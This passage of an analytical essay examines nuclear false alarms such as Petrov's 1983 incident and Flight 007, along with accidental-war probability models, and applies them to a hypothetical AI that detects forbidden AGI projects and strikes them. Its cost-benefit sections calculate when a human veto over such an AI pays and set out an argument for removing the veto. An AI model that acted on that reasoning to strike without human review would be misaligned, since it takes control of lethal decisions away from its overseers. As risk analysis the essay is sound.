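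Many accounts add that the ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence when Petrov had to decide. He had roughly ten minutes from the first alarm, and the radars could detect a warhead only once it had risen above the horizon, about halfway through its flight, so they would not yet have detected real missiles. The visual check may also have been weak evidence. Podvig writes that it failed to confirm the launches, but Chatham House says that bad weather made visual checking impossible, in which case the lack of confirmation was not evidence either way.

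Petrov had less to go on than the American officers of 1979 and 1980, who could see that working satellites and radars had detected no attack. He had only one kind of sensor and his beliefs about Americans and software, and he knew this was not much. In one interview he put the odds that the alarm was real at fifty-fifty, and in another he said he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. He could relax only after the supposed missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes later according to Sweeney (2022), *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*.

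Petrov's judgement may not have rested on the evidence alone. Bright Star Sound, a tribute site that collects his interviews, quotes him as saying that whenever he was on duty he thought about being responsible for starting a third world war, and that he had decided he would not be. If he meant this literally, he had partly decided how to respond before any alarm sounded. That leaning served him well on 26 September, but in a real attack it would have made him more likely to dismiss the warning.

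Petrov gave inconsistent accounts of what his colleagues would have done. He told the BBC that any other officer on that shift would have reported an attack, but he told a Danish newspaper that it was hard to know whether others would have acted differently. The second answer is safer to rely on because no other officer faced the same alarm.

### Sunlight on clouds

The defence minister received the findings of a high-level commission, which reportedly concluded that Oko's software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Forden, Podvig and Postol worked out the probable lighting. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 km up, and viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, almost along the Earth's surface. Soviet designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray infrared light. But when the alarm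 sounded, the sun lay directly beyond Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, as seen from the satellite. High clouds over the base, above much of the absorbing air, could then reflect sunlight straight into the sensor. This alignment can happen only near the equinox.

This explains why the crew's check found no fault. The sensor measured a real flash of infrared light, and the program followed its instructions. The count rose because the computer registered new launches as different clouds began to reflect the light, so what looked like growing confirmation was the same mistake repeated. Chatham House reports that Petrov also compared readings from other Oko satellites and that they agreed with the first. That account is hard to reconcile with an error that depended on one satellite's exact position, and the physical explanation is more convincing.

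The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic so that it could always see the missile fields from two very different angles, because sunlight could mislead one view but not both at once.

### Would anyone have launched?

Blair thought the danger was extreme. On American television in 2000, he said that Soviet leaders who learned of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide "would make a decision to retaliate". He said the whole Soviet system was nervous and on a hair trigger in 1983.

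There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were nervous about an American first strike. In 1981, under its chairman, Yuri Andropov, the KGB began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing one. Chatham House notes that the operation's reports were often inflated and increased the demand for more reports. By 1983 Andropov led the country. Wisniewski, writing for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, cites Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB head of foreign counterintelligence, who thought the risk was that Soviet leaders would expect an American attack and decide to strike first. Burr and Savranskaya report that almost every Soviet official whom Hines's team interviewed believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike.

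Podvig does not dispute any of this, but he argues that the alarm would not have led to a launch. Three higher centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, would have assessed it, and he finds no evidence that any of them was ready to believe it. Even if all three had, the leaders could have done no more than send the preliminary command and wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and there would have been none. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

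In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument, saying that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from one source. The statement adds little to Podvig's case, because the mission had an obvious interest in making it and the claim is too strong given American plans for launch on warning.

Blair asked what frightened leaders would do if told that an attack was certain and that they had two minutes. Podvig asked how such a message would have reached them and why they would have felt bound by the two minutes, and on both points the evidence favors him. He acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which is that the Soviet system was technically able to launch on warning, so only policy and the leaders' own judgement would have held them back.

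Testimony suggests that earlier Soviet leaders were reluctant to launch. Soviet witnesses recalled that Aleksei Kosygin, prime minister in the 1960s and 1970s, opposed launch on warning. In 1972 the leadership took part in a command exercise and heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. According to a general who was there, Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

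The Brezhnev story is one man's memory, told about twenty years later, and the analysts who collected it warned that time and selective recall distort such interviews. At most, it suggests that Brezhnev, having just heard the casualty figures, found the act frightening even in rehearsal. He died ten months before Petrov's alarm, and nobody knows how his successor Andropov, who was seriously ill by September 1983, would have reacted.

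On this evidence, Petrov did not prevent a nuclear war. He knew the instrument best and gave the centres above him a correct assessment within minutes, but they would probably have reached the same conclusion without him. He may have made it less likely that somebody would send the preliminary command, which Chatham House treats as the real danger that night. He could not know how much depended on him, and Podvig still credits him with "courage and guts".

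### What a machine would have done with the same signal

Much of the process on 26 September was already automatic. The computer classified the signal, rated its own reliability and sent the alarm upward without anyone's approval. Whether a fully automatic system would then have launched depends on the rule its designers had given it.

| Rule | Result on 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|
| Launch when satellites report an attack | Launches on five reflections of sunlight |
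| Launch when satellites and radars both report an attack | Waits until radars could detect the warheads, then does nothing |
| Launch when satellites report a large attack | Does nothing, but would also ignore a real attack by a few missiles |
| Launch only after nuclear explosions on home territory | Does nothing |

People who cite Petrov against automation have the first rule in mind, and they are right about that rule. The equipment check would not have helped, because it found no fault. But the last rule is close to the actual Soviet procedure, and a machine that followed it would have been as safe that night as Petrov was. The Soviet decision to wait for explosions gave more protection than Petrov did.

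The third rule is Petrov's own reasoning written down in advance. Chatham House points out that programmers could build the number of missiles into a warning algorithm, but could not list every circumstance that ought to raise doubt. Petrov could work out what was strange about a warning after he saw it, and a designer would hardly have thought to include some of his reasons, such as the suspiciously high reliability grade. A present-day AI model might be able to do this too, but only experiments can show how often it would.

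An enforcing AI could not wait for the equivalent of explosions, so it would have to act on something like the first or second rule. The second rule requires two kinds of evidence that can't be wrong for the same reason. Chip purchases and power readings might qualify, but two readings from the same meter would not, nor would judgments from two AI models trained on the same data.

### The order that nearly every command post ignored

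In the mid-1970s, about thirty Soviet command posts received a mistaken order to go on combat alert, and only one division obeyed it. This case is less dramatic, but it is more useful for judging how reliably people catch a bad order because so many posts received the same one. Podvig, relying on Yarynich's 2003 book, writes that the order went to the central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces and to the command posts of the missile armies and divisions.

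Yarynich called this order a "preliminary command", which makes the episode sound far worse than it was. The order would have raised readiness, as commanders might do in any crisis, but it did not unlock the missiles. The story comes from one author writing decades later, but Yarynich was in a good position to hear about such things, so it is moderately good evidence that an error happened and that most people caught it. Podvig does not report how the commanders spotted the error. They may have noticed something wrong with the message, telephoned each other, or known that there was no crisis.

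If the account is accurate, the commanders did very well, but even one failure in thirty can be too many. If each division could have fired on its own authority, the one that obeyed the false launch order would have started the war. If a launch had needed every division's consent, a single refusal would have prevented it, even with the same commanders and the same judgement.

Thirty automatic receivers would have done worse than the thirty commanders, because they would all have run the same program and obeyed. Adding more receivers could not have reduced this common-cause failure. Human commanders fail less uniformly because they differ in temperament and experience and can pick up a telephone. An enforcement system made of many copies of one AI model would lose this variety unless its designers used different models or kept people in some of the positions.

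### Two stories from the Cuban missile crisis

The best-known refusal other than Petrov's happened on 27 October 1962. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version, which Sweeney repeats, the captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire, but three officers had to agree, and one, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine flotilla and happened to be aboard.

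This version draws on the recollections that Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on B-59, published in 2002, but Orlov mentions no vote or veto. He described a hot submarine with an exhausted crew and no contact with Moscow. By his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov, who died in 1998, gave a talk about the voyage in 1997. He focused on a later moment, after the submarine had surfaced, when the captain might have mistaken warning fire from American aircraft for an attack, and he did not claim to have stopped a launch.

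There is strong evidence that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo the Americans did not know about, and fair evidence that its captain came close to preparing it for use. The evidence that one man's refusal prevented its use is weak. It probably helped that the captain could consult a calmer senior officer, who was aboard by chance.

The evidence for the second story is much weaker. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an account by John Bordne, a former airman who served with American nuclear cruise missiles on Okinawa. Bordne said that on 28 October 1962 his crew received a properly coded launch order for its four missiles. The senior officer, Captain William Bassett, thought it odd that the order had come without the highest alert level and that only one of the four targets was in the Soviet Union. By this account, Bassett stalled, had armed men stop another crew that wanted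 to launch, and telephoned for confirmation until a new order cancelled the first.

Bassett had died by the time the story appeared. Other veterans of the missile units on Okinawa told *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the American forces, that it could not have happened as Bordne described, and no document confirming it has been found. One uncorroborated account given half a century later is too weak to support any conclusion. If the story were confirmed, this would be the most important of these cases, because it would be the only one in which a crew refused an authenticated launch order rather than only doubting a warning.

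### Flight 007, when the doubts did not count

On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 and killed all 269 people aboard. The flight from New York to Seoul had gone off course after an autopilot error and crossed into Soviet airspace. According to Chatham House, Soviet radar operators had mistaken it for an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, which was flying off Kamchatka that night to watch for a Soviet missile test. The two aircraft crossed paths on radar, and the operators lost the RC-135 and picked up the airliner in its place. The RC-135 went home while the airliner flew on towards Soviet territory.

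In poor weather, ground controllers tried to identify the aircraft by counting its engines, but a 747 and an RC-135 both have four under the wings. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, reported that the plane was showing flashing lights, which a spy plane would not normally do, but nobody on the ground took this as a warning. He obeyed the order to fire. In 1996 he told *The New York Times* that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft, but had not told the controllers because they did not ask.

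In the recordings that Russia handed over in the early 1990s, a general further up the chain of command does suggest finding out whether the plane might be civilian. Another dismisses the idea because the plane has flown over Kamchatka.

Humans were in the loop at every stage of this decision, and the result was what President Reagan called a massacre. The evidence is far better than for the other cases, since it includes recordings, wreckage and an international investigation. The case also bears on the argument between Blair and Podvig, because the fighter belonged to the Air Defence Forces, the same service whose command centre would have reviewed Petrov's alarm. What that service had done 25 days earlier counts against relying on the good sense of the centres above Petrov. Podvig's better protection is the requirement for explosions, because it did not depend on anybody's good sense.

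The decision over Sakhalin also resembled launch on warning more than Petrov's did. The airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, so the officers thought they had to act within minutes or lose the chance, and a missile could not be called back once it was fired.

### Only survivors can collect these stories

Every false alarm in the nuclear record ended without nuclear war, but this does not show that people are good at catching them. If one had led to a full nuclear war, nobody would now be comparing case histories.

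Suppose a hundred worlds each face ten false alarms that would start a war unless somebody stopped them. If officers stop 95% of such alarms, about 60 of the worlds survive all ten. If officers stop only 70%, about three survive. Historians in every surviving world find ten alarms and ten successes, so they can't judge from that record alone how good their officers were. General George Butler, who took over the Strategic Air Command in 1991, credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention" (quoted by Russia Matters), and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most.

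The record is still useful because some of it escapes this filter. The archives record errors too small to end the world whether they ended well or badly, and these include two failures, Flight 007 and the division that obeyed the false alert order. The details of each near miss also help show how much luck was involved. If only one man's hunch had stood between a false alarm and a launch, survival would look like luck. Podvig argues that in 1983 several centres and a requirement for explosions before any launch stood in the way, and in that case survival needs less luck to explain it. So it matters whether the popular version of Petrov's story is true. People who tell it to show how much humans contribute also unintentionally make the system around him look worse than it probably was.

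A second bias in these cases makes doubt look better than it may be. No nuclear state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so every warning of a nuclear attack has been false and everyone who dismissed one was right. An officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would have had a perfect record throughout the Cold War. The cases therefore can't show how likely a person with a veto is to dismiss a real warning. Forbidden AGI projects could turn out to be much more common than nuclear attacks, in which case the same habit of doubt would sometimes let a real one through.

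### What made it possible to doubt

Petrov could doubt the warning because he had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and five missiles did not fit it. Podvig thinks officers could dismiss odd alarms more easily because the Soviets generally expected war to come only after a long crisis. Expectations can also mislead. The controllers who followed Flight 007 expected any large four-engined intruder to be an American spy plane, and an American spy plane had been there that night. Nobody has ever seen a hidden AGI project, so someone supervising an AI that looked for them would have less to go on than Petrov or the controllers did.

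He also knew how the machine failed. Blair, who had met him, said that Petrov had not learned to respond to warnings "by checking boxes and accepting computers' assessments as final", which is close to what the American officers of June 1980 did. Soviet operators in general distrusted their warning system, but such distrust is an awkward safeguard because it weakens every time engineers improve the system. It would be weakest toward an enforcing AI with a long record of being right. To doubt such an AI, a supervisor would need to know its particular blind spots, as Petrov knew his system's after weeks of debugging, and agencies would have to keep teaching people about them after failures had become rare.

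Petrov also had some time, though not much. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) quotes an interview in which he said, "There was no rule about how long we were allowed to think." Still, he felt every second of delay. The ten minutes were enough because nobody expected him to do anything irreversible at the end of them. The officers tracking Flight 007 also had minutes, but after that the plane would be out of Soviet airspace.

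Finally, the doubter needs enough standing that others will listen and act. Petrov commanded the shift, and officers at the higher centres wanted his opinion. Arkhipov was a senior officer whom the captain would naturally consult. Osipovich had a better view than anyone else of the aircraft he was about to destroy, but his role was to carry out the order, and he kept what he had seen to himself.

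The Soviet military did little to encourage other officers to act as Petrov had. Votintsev praised him at first, but investigators then questioned him hard about why he had not written up the events as they happened. He received a reprimand over the logbook and no reward. Forden and his co-authors report that Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat so they would not have to admit that the service had rushed flawed hardware into use. Petrov explained that if he had received a medal, other people would have had to take the blame for the system, including some very eminent scientists. "The subordinate cannot be cleverer than the boss," he told a British newspaper in 1998. An agency that gave its duty officers a veto over an enforcing AI would face the same conflict, since every justified veto would be evidence against the people who built the machine, so those people should not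 investigate the vetoes.

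## Probability models: how error rates turn into wrong strikes

No government has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. In the 1980s they began calculating it using NORAD's counts of its alarms. They divided the accident into steps, estimated how often each step would happen, and multiplied. Their answers differ enormously, mainly because they made different assumptions about how long leaders would have to decide and whether one fault could defeat several safeguards. Estimates of how often an enforcing AI would strike wrongly would depend on similar assumptions.

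### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) calculated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that a long crisis had about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They modelled the events between an alarm and a launch, using NORAD's data on false alarms. The figure holds only if the superpowers launch on warning. The three researchers thought this realistic because missiles with short flight times left almost no time to decide under any other posture, and because both governments seemed to expect that a serious crisis would force them into it.

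In models of this kind, an alarm is dangerous if leaders must decide whether to launch before officers can tell whether it is real. Officers can expose most false alarms within minutes. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used this approach in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. If the time officers need to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of y minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Their most likely value for y was 3.5 minutes. For a president prepared to launch on warning, their most likely decision time was about 20 minutes if the missiles seemed to come from Russian silos, and 3.25 minutes if they seemed to come from a submarine.

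These inputs make the result very sensitive to the type of missile. In 1983 NORAD recorded 255 conferences about possible threats, a rate that would produce about 21 in a 30-day crisis. With 20 minutes to decide, about 0.3% of alarms would outlast the deadline, and the chance of at least one doing so in the crisis would be about 6%. With 3.25 minutes, about 40% would outlast it, and at least one almost certainly would in the crisis. Wallace and colleagues calculated 50%, which lies between these two results, and recommended dismantling the missiles with short flight times.

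Their figure is the chance of a severe false alarm in a crisis that has already begun. They did not estimate how often such crises occur, and even after a severe false alarm, a leader would still have to decide to fire.

### One year or 19,467 years

The choice of which alarms to count was also open to objection. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, criticised a 1984 forerunner by Sennott and Crissey for treating every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. The number of these conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to the testing and calibration of more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for holding a conference, rather than to the system getting worse.

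Marsh counted only the more serious threat assessment conferences. There were six in the seven years covered by the table of conferences, all between 1978 and 1980, and Marsh treated this as one a year. If the president launched every time one type of sensor reported an attack, the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least one year.

Marsh then supposed that the president would launch only if satellites and radars both reported an attack, so two separate false alarms would have to overlap. With a 30-minute missile flight and three minutes to carry out a launch order, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. At one false alarm a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005%. The expected wait for such an overlap is then at least 19,467 years.

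This improvement depends on the two alarms having unrelated causes. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that fooled both types of sensor, the expected wait would fall to about 100 years, however reliable the sensors were otherwise. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later RAND paper, that requiring two types of sensor does not prevent false alarms that start outside the sensors, such as the one from the faulty chip in 1980. It also doesn't help when both types correctly detect a real launch but officers misunderstand it. The sensors helped in June 1980 only because people compared their readings with the display. A computer that accepted NORAD's message as already confirmed would have lacked that protection.

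Marsh also assumed peacetime. According to Blair's 1993 book on accidental nuclear war, which Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and a warning from any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis, one warning could come from intelligence reports and the other from a single faulty sensor. Blair also wrote that NORAD worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. Under those rules, Marsh's figure of 19,467 years would not apply in a crisis, when it was most needed.

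Marsh dismissed an earlier model by Bernard Bereanu, in which each superpower's warning system automatically triggered its launch system, and that launch triggered the other side's warning system. Marsh reasonably objected that people made the decisions at each of these points. The objection would fail if two rival states each ran an enforcing AI that could respond to an attack by the other by attacking too.

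### Calm periods and crises

The 2013 study, by researchers who worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is the most detailed of these models. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several events must all happen, and adds rates where any one event would be enough. In the study's tree, a mistaken launch happens only if a false alarm occurs, officers pass it up to the US president or the Russian leader, and that leader orders a launch.

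Barrett and colleagues based their false alarm figures on NORAD's conference counts from 1977 to 1983. They put the most likely rate of crises at one in 50 years, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis, and the upper limit at three in 50 years. They assumed that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. Because they were unsure of nearly every input, they ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range of values. They also ran two versions of the model because analysts disagree about whether leaders would believe an alarm when relations were calm.

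| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | If leaders might launch in calm periods too | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

On the average of Barrett and colleagues' inputs, a crisis would be under way only about 0.16% of the time, but crises account for half of the risk in the first version. Dividing the 1% in the second version by the yearly chance of a crisis implies that, very roughly, one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch. That seems high, and much of it comes from a guess about how likely a leader would be to launch. No leader has ever faced such an alarm in a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues let that chance be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely.

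The model's input for calm periods is even odder. It treats the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the only case in which a leader considered a launch and declined. With one such case, the formula for events that have never happened gives an average launch probability of one in three. Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm ever got that far. If he is right, there are no cases and the average rises to one in two, even though his account makes the Russian system look safer. The formula's result reflects how little anyone has observed, not how a leader would behave. Similarly, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the risk in the model, because fewer past alarms mean less evidence that officers handle them safely.

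They also treated Soviet and Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones, though in Podvig's reconstruction Soviet leaders would wait for nuclear explosions before launching. The alarm counts were 30 years old by 2013 because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

Barrett and colleagues admitted most of these problems and advised readers to trust ranges and trends more than particular values. They also checked their results against history, which is a weak test. The 37 years without a mistaken launch between 1975 and 2012 rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 8%. If the risk were 2% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of no mistaken launch in 37 years.

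The models' comparisons between policies are more useful than their total risk estimates. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median yearly risk in the crisis-only version would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%. Officers would have more time to resolve each false alarm, even though the sensors would be no better and false alarms no less frequent.

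### Why some analysts refuse to give a number

Two of the same researchers later helped build a broader model but did not estimate a probability. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and compiles 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. Estimating a probability from these would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who argue that many incidents came quite close, and one by Bruno Tertrais, who argues that none has come close since the Second World War.

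Baum and colleagues' list includes both the well-documented chip failure and the Okinawa missile story, which depends on one uncorroborated witness. They say the 1995 rocket nearly led Russia to launch, but Podvig's account contradicts this. They also expect that they found a larger share of American incidents, since the United States releases more documents, so comparing the countries' case counts would be misleading.

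Estimates can vary widely even when they rely on very few guesses. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineering professor, of a war growing out of another Cuban missile crisis. Hellman used history to estimate that an initiating event happens about 0.06 times a year and has a one-in-three chance of becoming a major crisis. He could only guess the chance that someone would then use a nuclear weapon and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war, and he put each between 10% and 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from the two guesses. The historical estimates were also uncertain because they were based on just three initiating events.

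Hellman has since moved to a much simpler method for a first estimate, which he uses in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020). A 10% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war is almost surely too high, because the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving the past 60 years. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before such a war. That leaves about 1%, by which he means 0.3% to 3%. He credits James Scouras, a former Pentagon scientist, with the warning that a detailed risk analysis needs great care to keep biases from affecting its conclusion.

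The simpler method is also biased. The argument against 10% relies on our having survived, which people in every surviving world would observe, and the argument against 0.1% is mostly an appeal to intuition. Hellman reports that most of the about 1,000 people he informally asked agreed with him on both, but this shows only that they share the intuition. A single overall figure also doesn't help in choosing between safeguards, and Hellman still favors detailed models for that.

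### A monitor that errs once in a million checks

Nobody has measured how often an AI would wrongly report a forbidden AGI project, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 data centres and other sites once a week, or 520,000 checks a year, and raises a false alarm in one check in a million. That is 0.52 false alarms a year, far fewer than the two or three a year that NORAD's spokesmen estimated for their equipment. If someone starts a real project once a decade and the monitor catches 90% of such projects, it raises 0.09 true alarms a year.

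Over a thousand years, this monitor would raise 520 false alarms and 90 true ones, so its alarm reliability is 90 out of 610, or about 15%. Most of its alarms would be false despite the one-in-a-million error rate because it makes 5.2 million checks for every real project, which produces about five false alarms per real project.

Suppose the system attacks a site every time it raises an alarm. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one wrong strike in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Barrett and colleagues used the same formula for mistaken launches. With 0.52 false alarms a year, the chance of at least one wrong strike within ten years is 99%.

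An alarm's reliability depends as much on the base rate, meaning how often real projects occur, as on the quality of the monitor. The table below varies the number of real projects and keeps the monitor the same. Its last column adds a second, independent check that rejects 99% of false alarms and confirms 90% of true ones.

| Real projects | Alarm reliability, one check | Alarm reliability, two checks |
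|---|---|---|
| One a year | 63% | 99% |
| One a decade | 15% | 94% |
| One a century | 2% | 61% |

The chance of a wrong strike within ten years is the same in every row because it depends only on false alarms. An enforcing AI that deterred people from starting projects would move down the table. That deterrence would make each alarm less trustworthy, and a supervisor who remembered the policy's early successes could easily miss the change.

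Confirming the one-in-a-million rate would also take years. By the statistical method that Barrett and colleagues used on the quiet years since 1975, it takes about three million checks without a false alarm, or nearly six years of operation, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Engineers could run simulated checks much faster, but the simulations would include only the kinds of innocent activity that the engineers had thought of.

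### A second check, and faults that defeat both

If the second check is truly independent, it reduces false alarms from 0.52 to 0.0052 a year and true alarms from 0.09 to 0.081. The share of alarms that are true rises from 15% to 94%, and the chance of a wrong strike within ten years falls from 99% to 5%. But the system then misses 19% of real projects instead of 10%.

Suppose instead that 10% of the false alarms, or 0.052 a year, come from a cause that defeats both checks. The second check still catches 99% of the others and lets through about 0.005 a year. In total, about 0.057 false alarms a year now get through, nearly eleven times as many as with independent checks. Reliability falls from 94% to 59%, and the ten-year risk of a wrong strike rises from 5% to 43%.

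| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks, with 10% of false alarms sharing a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 0.52 | 0.0052 | 0.057 |
| True alarms a year | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Alarm reliability | 15% | 94% | 59% |
| Wrong strike within ten years | 99% | 5% | 43% |

At this point, improving the second check would lower the ten-year risk only from 43% to 41%, even if it cleared every false alarm that did not share the common cause. A third check with the same weakness would add nothing.

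Shared causes of error need not involve a faulty sensor. If the approval for a legal training run was lost, a chip count and a power reading could both be accurate and still wrongly indicate that the site was breaking the rules. Barrett's analysis of Perimeter includes a similar case, in which a terrorist bomb near Moscow meets both of the system's launch conditions at once.

Designers would find the size of the shared portion the hardest number to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of false alarms defeat both checks, they would need to see about 29 false alarms in a row that did not defeat both. At 0.52 false alarms a year, this would take more than 50 years. A safety case for an enforcing AI would therefore depend mainly on an argument for why its checks could not fail together, and only slightly on its record.

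### When an alarm justifies a strike

Whether 15% or 94% is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Let p be alarm reliability, F the cost of a wrong strike and M the cost of leaving a real project alone. A strike on an alarm brings an expected loss of (1 − p)F, because the target may be innocent. Holding back brings an expected loss of pM, because the project may be real. Striking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

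p > F/(F + M)

At a reliability of 15%, a strike makes sense only if a missed project does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a wrong strike. At 94%, it makes sense even if a wrong strike is 15 times as harmful as a missed project. Engineers who set warning thresholds for other systems also start from false positive and false negative rates, an approach that *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* covers.

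This formula makes precise the argument that someone who expects extinction should accept many wrong accusations. But if M is large enough, it justifies a strike on almost any evidence. When M is more than 999 times F, the formula favors attacking even if only one alarm in a thousand is right. People who use it this way need to be confident about M. But M is a product of guesses, including the chances that the project would have succeeded, that success would have been catastrophic, and that a strike would have prevented it.

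F is easy to underestimate, especially if the target belongs to a nuclear-armed state. A correct strike could start the same war as a wrong one, but the simple formula assigns no harm to correct strikes. Counting F for every strike changes the condition to p > F/M. This threshold is noticeably higher than the simple formula's when F and M are close, and almost the same when M is many times larger than F.

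The formula also treats each alarm separately, so it ignores how governments would react to earlier wrong strikes. The single-check monitor would make nearly six wrong strikes for every real project it stopped. Governments would be very unlikely to leave it running after the second or third, so it would probably be shut down before it caught a real project.

### When a human veto pays

Suppose a person reviews every alarm and can stop the strike. Stopping a strike on an innocent target saves F, and stopping a strike on a real project costs M. Compared with striking on every alarm, the veto is worth having when:

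(1 − p)F × share of false alarms vetoed > pM × share of true alarms vetoed

Suppose a reviewer vetoes 90% of false alarms and 20% of true ones, and let F be the harm from a wrong strike and M the harm from a missed project. At 15% reliability, meaning that 15% of alarms are true, the veto prevents an average of 0.765F of harm per alarm and adds 0.03M, so it reduces total harm if M is less than 25.5 times F. At 94% reliability, it prevents only 0.054F and adds 0.188M. It then reduces total harm only if M is less than about 0.29F, so a wrong strike would have to be more than roughly three and a half times as bad as a missed project.

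| Alarm reliability | Striking on every alarm is better than never striking if | Adding the veto is better than striking on every alarm if |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | M is more than 5.7F | M is less than 25.5F |
| 59% | M is more than 0.7F | M is less than 3.1F |
| 94% | M is more than 0.06F | M is less than 0.29F |

Someone who puts M at 100 times F should remove the veto in every row. At 15% reliability, the veto would prevent 0.765F of expected loss per alarm but add 3F. This is the best numerical argument for an enforcing AI, and it holds even if the machine is usually wrong.

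The veto helps most when M and F are closer together. If M is twice F, a monitor whose alarms are real only 15% of the time should not be allowed to attack by itself. But after the reviewer removes 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the true ones, about 59% of the remaining alarms are real, which is enough to justify acting on them.

Estimates of F and M are too uncertain to show which case applies to AGI. Suppose a real project, left alone, has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the level of risk at which Scher and colleagues think a halt is justified. M is then 800 million expected deaths. Suppose also that a wrong strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, roughly the toll Hellman expects from a full-scale nuclear war. F is then 50 million expected deaths, so M is 16 times F, and at 15% reliability the veto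 saves more lives than it loses. If the chance of war is 1% instead, M is 80 times F and the veto loses more lives than it saves. Nobody knows whether 5% or 1% is closer, and someone who also counts the loss of all future generations would get a far larger M and reject the veto in both cases.

The reviewer's error rates are guesses too, although experiments can measure how readily people defer to machines. The assumption that a reviewer would catch 90% of false alarms is especially doubtful once the machine has two checks. In the example with a shared cause, the second check removes nearly all the ordinary false alarms, so about 92% of those that reach the reviewer come from the fault that fooled both checks. A reviewer who sees only the same evidence would probably be fooled as well. If the reviewer caught 90% of the ordinary false alarms and none of the others, the veto would stop only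 about 7% of the false alarms that reached it, and would be worthwhile only if M were less than about 0.26F, compared with 3.1F in the table. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the machine did not use, for example from a phone call to the agency that approves training runs.

The formula also assumes that officials who veto a strike get no second chance to stop the project. That would be true of a missile attack, but officials who doubt an alarm about a training run would usually have time to send inspectors and decide again. If a real project had only a 5% chance of finishing before they did, the expected loss from wrongly vetoing a strike on it would be 0.05M instead of M. The veto would then be worthwhile for any M up to 510 times F at 15% reliability, and up to about 5.7 times F at 94%. Deciding again helps only if officials have new information, because an official who reviews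 the same evidence a week later will probably make the same mistake.

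## Experiments: people and AI models making crisis decisions

A human veto over an enforcing AI is worth having only if the reviewer stops many more false alarms than true ones. The probability models relied on guesses about how often a reviewer would stop each kind, but experiments can measure something close to these rates. Researchers have asked volunteers to identify a target with a machine's advice, and have asked others to play a president facing incoming missiles. They have also put language models in command of simulated nuclear states, and recorded what AI agents do after seeing other agents cheat.

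### Wrong advice from a machine

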